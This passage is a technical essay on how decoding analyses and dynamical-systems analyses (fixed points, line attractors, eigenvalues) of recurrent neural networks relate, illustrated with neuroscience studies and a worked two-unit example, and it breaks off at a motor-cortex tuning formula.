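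To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of the pulse that switches it from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). As they increased the pulse, the state passed closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled at the new attractor. Decoding the three bits would have shown them what the network stores, but not how it switches. They also could not have inferred the mechanism from a standard network designed to store eight patterns, because the trained network, unlike those, has more than one saddle between some pairs of attractors.

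### From a fixed point to a named variable

The search would find the same 26 fixed points even if the researcher didn't know what the pulses meant. Claiming that one of the attractors represents (1, −1, −1) requires looking at the outputs there, or at the pulses that lead there, which amounts to a small coding analysis. The dynamical analysis identifies a vehicle and shows that it lasts, but it doesn't determine what the vehicle represents.

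The same is true of line attractors. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, with zero input, their review classifiers had approximate fixed points arranged along a line. These points let the networks keep a running total, because the state stays where the last emotive word left it. A researcher might then claim that position along the line holds the accumulated evidence. This is true only if the state keeps its position when no evidence arrives, each piece of evidence moves it by an amount that matches its strength, and the output depends on where it ends up. An eigenvalue of 1 establishes only the first condition. The original register's count meets the first two conditions but not the third.

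### Choices that change the answer

A numerical search rarely brings q to exactly zero, so the researcher must choose a cutoff. Sussillo and Barak set it at 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop network. They also trained a network of 100 units to receive pulses of varying size and output the average of the last two. An engineer would probably have stored these two continuous quantities in a plane of fixed points, with one dimension for each. The trained network had only two fixed points, but a search with a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The state drifts so slowly there that Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds to trace its path, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. The network would seem to have no way to store both quantities if the researcher used only the strict cutoff, but the looser one reveals an approximate plane attractor that holds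 them.

Sussillo and Barak argue that the looser cutoff is justified because few realistic tasks need infinite memory, and because noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one. They also tested it by replacing the network with a series of linear approximations, using at each moment the one for the nearest slow point. The substitute stored each new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, and moved the previous pulse into the older slot with an error of 0.074.

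A sensible cutoff would therefore depend on how far the state could drift during the task. Published cutoffs vary widely. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point when q is below 10⁻¹⁰, while *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) uses 7 × 10⁻³. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the papers define q slightly differently and their networks' activity may differ in scale. The 2023 paper also merges candidates that lie within a distance of 1 of each other, which could reduce a short line attractor to a single point.

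A search can also miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a network with 17 fixed points. An exact method can find all of them, while an approximate search with the same computing budget generally missed some. The exact method works only for certain networks, so most others may have more fixed points than a report lists.

A network's fixed points can depend on which input is held constant. If the one-unit network receives a constant input of 1 instead of 0, it has a single fixed point, near 0.995, and can't store anything. Zero is the natural choice for the flip-flop network, which has to hold its memories between pulses, when its input is zero. Zero would have been the wrong choice for another of Sussillo and Barak's networks, which received a constant input specifying one of 51 frequencies and had to output a sine wave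 at that frequency. They left the input on and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Those fixed points did not exist without the input.

The frequencies calculated from the eigenvalues of the linear approximation closely matched all 51 targets, even though the sine-wave network never comes close to the fixed points in the middle of its oscillations. The approximation might well have failed at that distance, but Sussillo and Barak confirmed that the linear part of the dynamics was at least twice as large as the next term along every trajectory.

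Fixed-point analysis may not work as well on other networks. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, warn that linear approximations tend to be good only locally. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated that the fixed points of a standard chaotic network and the network's activity occupy separate shells of state space. Even a complete list of such a network's fixed points could therefore describe states that the network never visits. As a precaution, *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) tries counting a fixed point only if it lies within a distance of 1 of a state that the network visited.

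Vyas and colleagues find plots of two or three dimensions instructive but recommend doing any quantitative analysis in enough dimensions to capture nearly all the variance. In the flip-flop network, the first three principal components show the eight memories clearly. But the input pulses that switch the network between memories move its state in other directions, which a plot of those components leaves out.

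### Evidence that the brain receives and ignores

Neuroscientists disagree about what happens in the brain to evidence that an animal has learned to ignore. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques to watch a patch of moving red and green dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which feature to report, so the same dots could require opposite answers. The monkeys learned to use the relevant feature and largely ignore the other. According to a widely accepted theory, the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the relevant evidence builds up into a choice.

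Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals in and around one part of the prefrontal cortex. They reduced the activity to 12 principal components and used linear regression to find an axis in state space for each of four variables: choice, motion, colour and context. Relevant evidence gradually moved the state along the choice axis. Motion also moved the state along the motion axis, by a similar amount whether or not it was relevant. Strong irrelevant motion moved it further than relevant motion of medium strength, although it had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices. The pattern was the same for colour in one monkey but unclear in the other. The team concluded that irrelevant evidence enters the prefrontal cortex but is not integrated into the choice.

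The remaining question is how evidence can enter a network without affecting its choice. The team could not inspect the connections in the monkeys' brains, so they trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task. They searched for its fixed points separately in each context, with the context input on and the motion and colour inputs off. Each context had its own approximate line attractor, with a point attractor at each end, one for each choice. The two lines are separated along the context axis, so a plot without that axis would not show the gap.

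The eigenvalues alone did not explain which evidence the network would integrate. A brief pulse of either motion or colour pushed the state some way along the line in both contexts. What differed was the route by which the state then relaxed back to the line. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce the effect. Let x be the position along the line and y the distance from it, and suppose that a pulse of motion adds (1, 1) to the state and a pulse of colour adds (1, −1). The update rules are:

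- motion context: (x, y) becomes (x + y/2, y/2)
- colour context: (x, y) becomes (x − y/2, y/2)

In the motion context, a motion pulse takes the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The state then moves through (1.5, 0.5) and (1.75, 0.25) toward (2, 0), so the network has integrated the pulse. In the colour context, the same pulse also takes the state to (1, 1), but the state then returns through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) toward (0, 0). For a colour pulse, the outcomes are reversed.

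Both rules have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5 and the same line of fixed points. They differ in the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1, which is the row vector s for which sJ = s. In this example, s is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. Multiplying s by a pulse gives the pulse's lasting effect on x. For a motion pulse, that effect is 1 + 1 = 2 in the motion context and 1 − 1 = 0 in the colour context. Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. In their network, it was parallel to the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one at every point along each line.

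The network's activity stayed displaced along the motion and colour axes for as long as the dots were on, whereas the monkeys' activity returned to the choice axis sooner. The line attractor depended on the training. A network trained only on strong evidence and without internal noise developed a saddle instead, from which the state moved quickly to one of the two choices. This network selected the relevant evidence in the same way, but its state ended in the same position whether the evidence for a choice was weak or strong, so it would be false to claim that the position holds the accumulated evidence.

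### The same recordings, with the opposite result

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reanalysed the monkey recordings and found that irrelevant evidence is suppressed. They fitted a small circuit to the activity:

y = Qx,  dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u),  z = w_out x

Here y is the recorded activity, x is the activity of eight nodes, u is the task input and z is the choice. The function f replaces negative values with zero. Each column of Q is one node's direction in state space. There are two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice, and the matrix w_rec contains the connections among them. The fitting program adjusts Q and all the connections until the circuit reproduces the recorded activity and the choices. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the nodes for the feature that was irrelevant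 in that context. The monkeys' activity along the circuit's motion and colour axes was significantly weaker when the corresponding feature was irrelevant.

Regression finds the axis along which activity best tracks motion, using a model in which motion, context and choice do not influence one another. In the latent circuit model, the nodes must be able to produce the activity and the choices by influencing one another. This model assumes that a small circuit can describe the task-related activity and that its nodes correspond to variables the researchers chose in advance. Langdon and Engel showed that the interactions between nodes explain why the two methods gave different results. When they set all the connections in w_rec to zero and refitted the model, they found axes with little suppression, as Mante and colleagues had.

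In the two-dimensional example, the same trajectories can support both conclusions. After a motion pulse, y goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 in both contexts, so a researcher who measures motion by y will report that context makes no difference. A researcher who measures motion by x + y will report suppression, because the sum stays at 2 in the motion context but falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5 in the colour context. The suppression in this example appears only because x + y mixes motion with choice. Langdon and Engel checked for that explanation in the monkeys and ruled it out.

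Langdon and Engel then used artificial networks of 50 units to test which kind of axis matters for behaviour. In one network, a linear decoder found a strong signal for irrelevant motion, although that signal was suppressed along the circuit's motion axis. Pushing the activity along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices, but an equally strong push along the decoder's axis had little effect. The decoder's signal was therefore real, but the choices hardly depended on it. Langdon and Engel also found selection vectors in their networks, and regard them as a local linear description of the same inhibition. So for these networks the selection-vector and inhibition accounts are compatible, and whether irrelevant motion is "represented" depends on which axis the claim refers to.

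The case for suppression in the monkeys is weaker, because nobody could push their activity along the two axes. Langdon and Engel instead looked at trials in which motion and colour pointed to opposite choices. As their account predicts, irrelevant evidence was less suppressed when the monkeys chose wrongly. However, the circuit's eight directions accounted for only 11.0% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7.0% in the other's. The disagreement is also partly about degree, since Mante and colleagues had seen irrelevant evidence weaken somewhat but judged the effect too small to explain the behaviour.

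Other analyses have not settled the matter. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used another method to look for task variables and found that the prefrontal cortex encodes both relevant and irrelevant evidence, in a form that changes over time. Langdon and Engel argue that methods that don't model interactions are biased toward finding signals that context does not affect. But such methods can detect suppression in some cases. *Shifts in attention drive context-dependent subspace encoding in anterior cingulate cortex* used decoders to study a different brain region in mice and found that irrelevant signals were weaker.

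Models that include dynamics can also leave more than one answer open. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted linear dynamical models to prefrontal recordings from monkeys. In one model, context changed the recurrent dynamics, as in the network that Mante and colleagues had trained. In the other, context subtly changed the inputs. The two models fitted the recordings equally well.

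## Running both analyses on the same network

With the monkey recordings, nobody knows in advance what a decoder or a dynamical model ought to find, so a disagreement between the two is hard to interpret. A network of two units is small enough to work out both results exactly. Suppose that both units receive the same input u at every step:

h₁(t+1) = h₁(t) + u(t)

h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t) + u(t)

The network's output is h₁. Both units start at zero and receive 20 independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. At the end, unit 1 holds the sum of all 20 inputs. Unit 2 holds the latest input, plus half of the one before it, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The claim to test is that unit 2 represents the latest input.

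### Two descriptions of two units

For the coding analysis, a researcher fits a linear decoder for the latest input. When the decoder reads only one unit, the best possible R² is the squared covariance of the unit and the variable, divided by the product of their variances. The latest input enters each unit with a weight of 1 and is independent of the earlier inputs, so its covariance with each unit is 1. The variance of unit 2 is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 4/3, so its R² is 0.75. The variance of unit 1 is 20, so its R² is 0.05.

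A decoder that reads both units has to allow for the overlap between them. Their covariance is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or about 2, and the weights with the smallest squared error satisfy

20w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

2w₁ + (4/3)w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ ≈ −0.03 and w₂ ≈ 0.79. Since each unit's covariance with the latest input is 1, R² is the sum of the two weights, about 0.76. The small negative weight on unit 1 subtracts some of the older inputs that unit 2 still contains. These values are for unlimited data, so held-out testing would not lower R². Many researchers would accept them as evidence that unit 2 represents the latest input.

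For the dynamical analysis, the researcher sets the input to zero. Unit 1 then keeps its value indefinitely, while the value of unit 2 halves at every step and is mostly gone after a few. The eigenvalues are therefore 1 and 0.5. Every state with h₂ = 0 is a fixed point, so the axis of unit 1 is a line attractor.

Both descriptions are correct, but neither the decoder's score nor the eigenvalues show whether the output depends on unit 2. It does not, because nothing passes from unit 2 to unit 1 or to the output. Adding any number to h₂ at any time would leave the output unchanged. The output depends on the latest input only through unit 1, where that input is one of 20 equal contributions.

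### Which results depend on the axes

Training could just as well have produced a network whose units are mixtures of these two. Let a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. This rotates the axes of state space by 45 degrees, and the update rules become

a(t+1) = 0.75a(t) − 0.25b(t) + √2 u(t)

b(t+1) = −0.25a(t) + 0.75b(t)

If the output reads (a − b)/√2, the rotated network responds to every sequence of inputs exactly as the original does. But the latest input does not enter b, so b has an R² of 0. The covariance of the latest input with a is √2, and the variance of a is (20 + 4/3 + 4)/2, or about 12.7, so a has an R² of 2/12.7, or about 0.16. A researcher who recorded one unit at a time would find a unit for the latest input in the original network and none in the rotated one. A decoder that reads both units can undo the rotation with its weights, so it still scores 0.76. The eigenvalues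 of the new rules are 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same as in the original network.

Principal component analysis gives the same misleading result in both networks. Unit 1 varies so much more than unit 2 that the first component lies almost along unit 1's axis, in the direction (0.99, 0.11). That component accounts for 20.2 of the total variance of 21.3, or 94.7%. Its covariance with the latest input is 0.99 + 0.11 = 1.10, so its R² is 1.10²/20.2, or about 0.06. A researcher who kept enough components to explain 94% of the variance would keep only the first and lose nearly all trace of the latest input. Raising the threshold to 95% would keep both components and give a score of 0.76.

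The scale of each unit affects the result of this method too. If unit 2 had ten times the input weight and ten times the activity, the first component would lie mostly along unit 2 and have an R² of 0.73.

| Result | Original units | Axes rotated by 45° | Unit 2 multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of each unit alone | 0.05 and 0.75 | 0.16 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.75 |
| R² of both units together | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
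| Variance along the first principal component | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| R² of the first principal component | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Eigenvalues | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |
| Change in output after a push along unit 2's original direction | none | none | none |

The joint score, the eigenvalues and the effect of the push stay the same under both changes, and under any other invertible linear change of axes. A nonlinear change can alter some measures and not others. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and unit 2's value is exp(h₂) instead of h₂. Its R² for the latest input drops from 0.75 to about 0.36, because the relation is no longer linear. The mutual information between the unit's value and the latest input stays at 1 bit, because the exponential can be undone. The eigenvalue also stays at 0.5. The fixed point moves from 0 to 1, and the update rule with no input becomes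 the square root, which has a slope of 0.5 at 1.

The two kinds of invariant also differ in whether they depend on the data. After only two inputs, the decoder that reads both units would score 1 instead of 0.76, because two numbers are enough to work out two unknown inputs. The eigenvalues are the same after two steps as after 20. Invariance therefore shows only that a result doesn't reflect the choice of axes. The result may still depend on the data, and it may describe something that the output ignores, as the joint score does.

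### Predicting one result from the other

Because the example is linear, the researcher can calculate the decoder's scores from the eigenvalues. If a unit's signal shrinks by a factor λ at each step and the unit has run for a while, the decoder's R² for the input k steps before the latest one is (1 − λ²)λ²ᵏ. For unit 2, this formula gives scores of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05 for the three most recent inputs. A researcher who had only the decoder's scores could also infer an eigenvalue of 0.5, because each score is a quarter of the one before. For unit 1, whose eigenvalue is 1, all 20 inputs score the same 0.05.

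This is the simplest form of cross-validation between analyses, and it is most useful when the analyses disagree. If consecutive inputs had resembled one another, the decoder could have estimated the older ones from the newer ones. Its scores would have declined more slowly than the eigenvalue predicts, giving the researcher a reason to check the data before concluding that the network had a longer memory.

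The prediction covers how the network divides its memory among inputs, but the total is also limited. *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) describes a measure called memory capacity, which adds up the best linear decoder's scores for every past input. When the inputs are independent and the outputs linear, the sum cannot exceed the number of units. The two-unit network reaches the limit of 2, and each unit alone accounts for 1. Unit 1's capacity is spread evenly over 20 inputs, while three quarters of unit 2's is for the latest input.

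### An agent that compares two sizes

Beer and Williams (2015) looked for similar connections in a nonlinear network that nobody had designed. The network controls a simulated agent that watches objects fall toward it. In the task, which Beer describes in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, the agent sees two objects of different sizes in turn and must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. The agent can only watch the first object, the cue. Sensing the second object, the probe, is not enough to determine the answer, so something has to preserve the cue's size until the probe arrives.

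An evolutionary algorithm set the network's parameters. It repeatedly scored a population of candidate networks on the task and replaced poor ones with altered copies of good ones. The score depended on whether a network caught and avoided the right objects, not on how it remembered or compared anything.

Beer and Williams first analysed the agent with information theory. At each moment of the trial, they measured the mutual information between each neuron's activity and the size of the cue, the size of the probe, or the relation between the two sizes. They did this by comparing trials with different objects. This let them follow information about the cue from neuron to neuron and see where it remained after the cue had gone. They also found a neuron that came to carry information about relative size as the probe fell. The agent needs this information for its choice.

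Pooling all moments into one estimate, as is usual, would have hidden this sequence. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool* (2021) points out that measuring information moment by moment can distinguish what a network has stored from what it is receiving. This requires many more trials, because each moment needs its own reliable estimate. *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* does this for the best of 100 networks evolved on the same kind of task. At first, while the cue is visible, only the environment carries information about it. Then the network and the environment carry the same information, and during the delay only the network carries it. A decoder fitted to all the moments together could have recovered the cue's size without showing that the network had stored it.

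The sensory input changes constantly as the object falls and the agent moves, so for the dynamical analysis Beer and Williams held the input at its value at one moment, found the attractors the network would have if that input lasted, and repeated this for later moments. They call this a quasistatic approximation. Early in the probe's fall there is a single attractor, and the network's state moves toward it regardless of the cue. Later there are two attractors, and the trials split into two bundles, one moving toward each. The two bundles correspond to catching and avoiding.

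A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of attractors as an input varies. The earlier one-unit network, which can store a bit with no input but not with a constant input of 1, undergoes a saddle-node bifurcation between those two inputs. As the input rises, the network's negative attractor and its unstable fixed point approach each other, and they meet and vanish at an input of about 0.53.

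*Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* summarises an earlier paper by the same two researchers, which used another version of the task and connected particular neurons to these events. The state of one neuron correlated with the size of the first object. Whether the agent caught the second object depended on whether another neuron switched on or off. A saddle-node bifurcation, whose timing and location depended on the second object, linked the first neuron's state to the other's switching. The information measures showed that the first neuron suddenly gained and then lost information about object sizes, and that a rapid gain of information about relative size followed.

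The two analyses of the 2015 agent agree about when the decision happens. The neuron's information about relative size is greatest while the catching and avoiding trajectories are furthest apart, and the bifurcation explains why they separate. The peak in information should coincide with the separation because a reading of the neuron cannot reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial while their trajectories overlap. If half the trials call for catching, knowing which kind a trial is amounts to 1 bit. The neuron provides less than that during the overlap and the whole bit once the trajectories have separated completely along its axis.

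The descriptions still don't reduce to each other. Mutual information is a property of a set of trials, so it can change when the researcher tests a different range of sizes on the same network, while the attractors under a given input stay the same. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models as a tool* describes an example from single neurons, due to Butts and Goldman. The stimulus about which a neuron carries most information can lie at the peak of its tuning curve or where the curve is steepest, depending on the range and number of stimuli in the experiment. As in the flip-flop network, naming the attractors required information from outside the dynamical analysis. Beer and Williams could call them "catch" and "avoid" only because they knew what the agent did afterwards.

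Beer regards information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses, and thinks it is more useful to study how their explanations connect than to ask which is right. The 2015 study supports this view for one small agent, but the same researchers ran both analyses and then looked for the links, which is a weaker test than a blind prediction. The result also may not extend to every agent that solves the task. Beer mentions that evolution produced some strategies that depend strongly on the body and others that hardly do. An agent that relies on its body could keep part of its record of the cue in its own position, and an analysis restricted to neurons would miss that part.

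### Thousands of networks on the same task

If the two analyses describe the same computation, we might expect networks that learn the same task to look alike under both. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 2,880 networks per task. They covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights, with 30 random starts for each combination. The three tasks were the three-bit flip-flop, producing sine waves at a requested frequency, and a version of the monkeys' task in which the network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other.

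The team used SVCCA to compare how the networks represented their inputs. It keeps the principal components that explain about 95% of the variance in each network's activity, then finds the weighted sums of the two networks' activity that correlate most closely. Rotating or stretching the axes doesn't affect the second step, so a large distance between two networks usually reflects more than a different choice of axes. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks.

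To compare dynamics, the team reduced each flip-flop network to a diagram with its fixed points as nodes. They started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point, recorded where it went, and used the proportion of runs that went to each node as the strength of the arrow to it. A typical network had the eight attractors and connecting saddles described by Sussillo and Barak, and the diagrams were very similar across architectures. The fixed points of the sine-wave networks also showed no systematic differences between architectures, and the frequencies calculated from their eigenvalues differed only slightly.

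In the third task, an untrained network could have a higher SVCCA similarity to a trained network than two trained networks with different activation functions had to each other. This makes the coding comparison look especially unreliable, because SVCCA similarity did not mainly reflect the ability to do the task.

Dynamics may vary across networks too, not only coding. A diagram of fixed points leaves out distances, curvature and speed, so two networks have fewer ways to differ in it. The team also had to discard flip-flop networks with an unusual number of fixed points, because the method can compare only diagrams of the same size. These were less than 10% of the population, but they were the ones most likely to break the pattern. For the integration task, the diagrams did cluster by activation function. Plain recurrent networks integrated evidence along one direction with an eigenvalue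 of 1, while gated architectures had many eigenvalues near 1 and integrated it along several directions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues count these as essentially the same strategy, but the difference could matter a good deal for a claim about which activity holds the accumulated evidence.

### Measuring the difference between two dynamics

Dynamical similarity analysis avoids the need for matching fixed points. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, present a quicker version of it. The researcher records both networks over time and adds delayed copies of the activity to each recording, which makes it possible to approximate nonlinear dynamics with a linear rule in a larger space. The next step is to fit a matrix to each network that predicts its next state from the present one. The distance between the networks is then

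d(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where A₁ and A₂ are the fitted matrices, C ranges over rotations and reflections, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So the method searches for the rotation that makes one network's rule look as much as possible like the other's.

The formula, applied directly to the update rules of the two-unit example, gives a distance of zero between the original network and its rotated version. It gives a distance of 0.5 between the two-unit network and the idle cash register, whose eigenvalues are both 1, because one eigenvalue differs by that amount. Behrad and colleagues tested their version on a network whose fixed points form a ring. They measured no difference in the dynamics when they deformed the ring without breaking it, but they did measure one when they turned it into a line.

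The measure still depends on choices such as how many directions to keep in the fitted matrix. Behrad and colleagues note that keeping too many adds spurious dynamics and keeping too few loses essential ones, and they propose an automatic rule for choosing the number. A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't include the network's output. If the two-unit network output h₂ instead of h₁, its output would reflect mostly recent inputs instead of a running total, but its measured distance from the original network would be zero.

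### Solutions that ordinary training misses

The similarity that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found could mean that the tasks require certain fixed points, or only that ordinary training tends to find them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated these possibilities by penalising the usual solution. They trained a reference network normally, then trained a new one with an added penalty that increased with how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the reference network's activity from the new network's. They excluded the activity that drives the output, since two networks that produce the same output must share it. They also trained a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

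The penalty measures how well the reference can be reconstructed from the new network. If it had measured how well the reference predicted the new network, the new network could have avoided the penalty by running the usual solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity. That does not work here, because the usual solution could still be decoded from the new network.

On the task of adding up one of two inputs, all 40 normally trained networks learned the standard solution, with a line of approximate fixed points for each context. The first penalised network had no such lines. Its activity oscillated, and its trajectories in the two contexts differed in shape rather than in the region of state space they occupied. A linear decoder could identify the context accurately in the normal networks, but similar accuracy in this one required a nonlinear decoder.

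The flip-flop results differ even more from what Sussillo and Barak found. The first penalised network had no fixed points that stabilised any memory state. The second had a fixed point near each memory state, but none was stable. Dynamical similarity analysis placed the penalised networks far outside the range of normal networks on all three of Qian and Pehlevan's tasks.

The remaining task was to remember an angle. Normal networks store the angle in a ring of fixed points, and the direction that encodes it stays constant during the delay. In the first penalised network, that direction rotated along with the activity. Both standard methods can miss such a memory. Suppose a two-unit network rotates its state by 90 degrees at each step. A stored value of 3 goes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), then (−3, 0), then (0, −3). The network never loses the value, but its only fixed point is at zero, and a decoder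 fitted at the start would output 3, 0, −3 and 0. The memory is detectable from the eigenvalues, which are complex numbers of size exactly 1. A researcher who knew the rate of rotation could rotate the decoder at the same rate and recover 3 at every step.

These alternatives differ from the usual solutions in when they succeed and fail. Normal networks were usually better under the training conditions, and the penalised flip-flop networks made small but visible errors. But one penalised network was moderately better at adding up very noisy inputs, and another was much better at holding an angle when both the noise and the memory load were high. Qian and Pehlevan acknowledge that the stable linear coding of normal networks is closer to what neuroscientists have recorded from animals doing similar tasks. Still, the task alone does not determine the solution, so a researcher cannot infer from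 a network's remembering three bits that it has eight attractors, or from the absence of attractors that it remembers nothing.

### The same activity from different circuits

Networks can also have matching activity but produce it in different ways. In *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* (2022), Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano trained networks of 200 units to respond after either 3 or 6 seconds. In one version of the task, a steady input indicated the interval throughout the trial. In the other, one of two brief signals indicated it at the start. Both versions required the same outputs, and twenty networks learned each.

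Many of these networks kept time with a sequence, in which units became active one after another. For a single interval, the sequences looked similar in both groups. A decoder could estimate elapsed time from either, so a researcher might report that both kinds of network represent it in the same way.

The difference appeared when the team gave the networks inputs that were not used in training. Networks trained on the first version produced intermediate intervals when the steady input was set to an intermediate level. Networks trained on the other version produced either a short or a long interval when given an even mixture of the two brief signals, and which one they produced could vary from trial to trial. The steady input was responsible for this difference, because networks that received only a brief version of it also tended to produce one interval or the other. The groups also differed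 in their connections and in how well they withstood noise.

Comparing the two intervals would have given the researcher a clue. Zhou and colleagues distinguish three ways for a network to produce both. For the long interval, it can run the short interval's sequence at half speed, run that sequence and then continue with additional units, or use an unrelated sequence. In all three cases, a decoder can be fitted to read the time during either interval. The cases differ in whether a decoder fitted on one interval would work on the other, and in what its output would be. Halfway through a 6-second interval, a decoder fitted on the short interval would output 1.5 seconds if the sequence were slowed and 3 seconds if it were extended. So the claim that a network represents "time" leaves open whether it represents seconds or the fraction of the interval that has passed.

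### Deriving the coding from the dynamics

The calculation of decoding scores from an eigenvalue of 0.5 works only for a linear network. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, make a comparable calculation for nonlinear networks. They calculate how far the network's state would move if a task variable, such as the strength of the evidence, changed slightly. The larger this distance, the more the states produced by nearby values of the variable differ, and the easier those values are to tell apart.

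Let A be the change in the state per small change in the variable. It starts at zero and follows

dA/dt = J A + B du/dκ

where J is the Jacobian at the network's present state, B holds the input weights, and du/dκ is the effect of the variable κ on the input. New differences enter through the last term, and the network's own dynamics stretch, shrink or rotate the differences already there. The equation needs no fixed points, so it also applies while the state is moving quickly.

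In the earlier two-dimensional example of evidence that a network receives and ignores, the calculated squared distance between a trial with a pulse of motion and one without it is 2 right after the pulse in either context. It then grows toward 4 when motion is relevant, but falls to 0.5 and then to about 0.1 when colour is relevant. If every reading contains some noise, a decoder for irrelevant motion would do well right after the pulse and poorly a few steps later.

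Pellegrino and Chadwick found this kind of compression in a network trained on a task of that type. During a trial, the region of state space that the network occupied changed shape so that differences in irrelevant evidence became small. They call this warping. In a nonlinear network, warping can vary across the region, pulling some values of a variable apart and pushing others together.

They also proved that if m numbers are enough to specify an entire sequence of inputs, the network's states lie on a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions, with the extra one for time. This limit is informative for many laboratory tasks because m is small. By their count, it is 1 for a timing task and 2 for working memory or decision-making. For navigation, m is infinite because the animal can take any path, so the limit rules nothing out. The measure also counts movement in every direction of state space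 equally. In the two-unit network, it would include the trace of the latest input in unit 2, even though that trace never reaches the output.

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, approach the problem from the other side and build a link between coding and dynamics into the definition of what a network computes with. They assume that a few hidden variables κ are weighted sums of the activity r of many neurons, and that these variables and the input u together determine how the activity changes:

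κ = N r,  τ dr/dt = −r + G(κ, u)

Here N is a matrix of weights and G is a nonlinear function. Multiplying the second equation by N gives

τ dκ/dt = −κ + N G(κ, u)

A linear decoder can read the variables in κ, as in a coding analysis, and these variables follow their own rule, which doesn't include the individual neurons, as in a dynamical analysis. If training can also make that rule approximate any other rule, Dinc and colleagues call the system of variables a latent processing unit.

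In one demonstration, a network learned to remember two bits with only two hidden variables. Four attractors appeared in the plane of those variables, one for each combination of bits. A constant input to one channel removed two of them. The researcher could see this bifurcation in a two-dimensional picture and also knew exactly how each neuron contributed to it.

The equations still hold if every κ is replaced by Tκ, where T is any invertible matrix. The framework therefore identifies the hidden variables only as a set, not individually, just as the decoder of both units in the two-unit example gave the same score for any choice of axes. A variable can also follow a self-contained rule without affecting the output. In the two-unit network, h₁ and h₂ each follow a rule that does not involve the other, but the output uses only h₁.

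Dinc and colleagues argue that the framework explains how the brain can behave consistently even though individual neurons change their tuning over days and weeks. In their simulations, nearly every neuron changed what it coded for while the hidden variables kept the same dynamics. In such a network, a claim about the hidden variables would have remained true even after a claim about one neuron's tuning had become false.

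They also estimate how much data each kind of analysis needs. Recording a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode a variable from the activity at one moment almost as well as possible. Predicting how that activity will change over several seconds may require recording millions of neurons, because small errors add up when estimating a slow process built from fast neurons. In an artificial network, every unit is available, so this is not an obstacle. A researcher recording from a brain, however, may have ample data for a decoder but far too little to check it against the dynamics.

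## A dispute that both analyses could fit: the motor cortex

The motor cortex is a brain region that helps plan and produce voluntary movements. Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about whether its neurons represent features of a movement, such as direction or speed, or generate the movement without representing any of them. Beer and Williams could check a coding analysis against a dynamical one because they knew their agent's equations, but nobody knows the equations of the motor cortex. Each side has reproduced the other's main evidence in its own models, and the dispute has continued.

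### Neurons with a preferred direction

The coding account goes back to an experiment by Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*. Four monkeys moved a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights around it. Of 323 motor cortex cells that were active during the task, 241 fired most for one direction and gradually less for directions further away from it. In about three quarters of those cells, the firing rate D followed a cosine:

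D = b₀ + c₁ cos(θ − θ₀)

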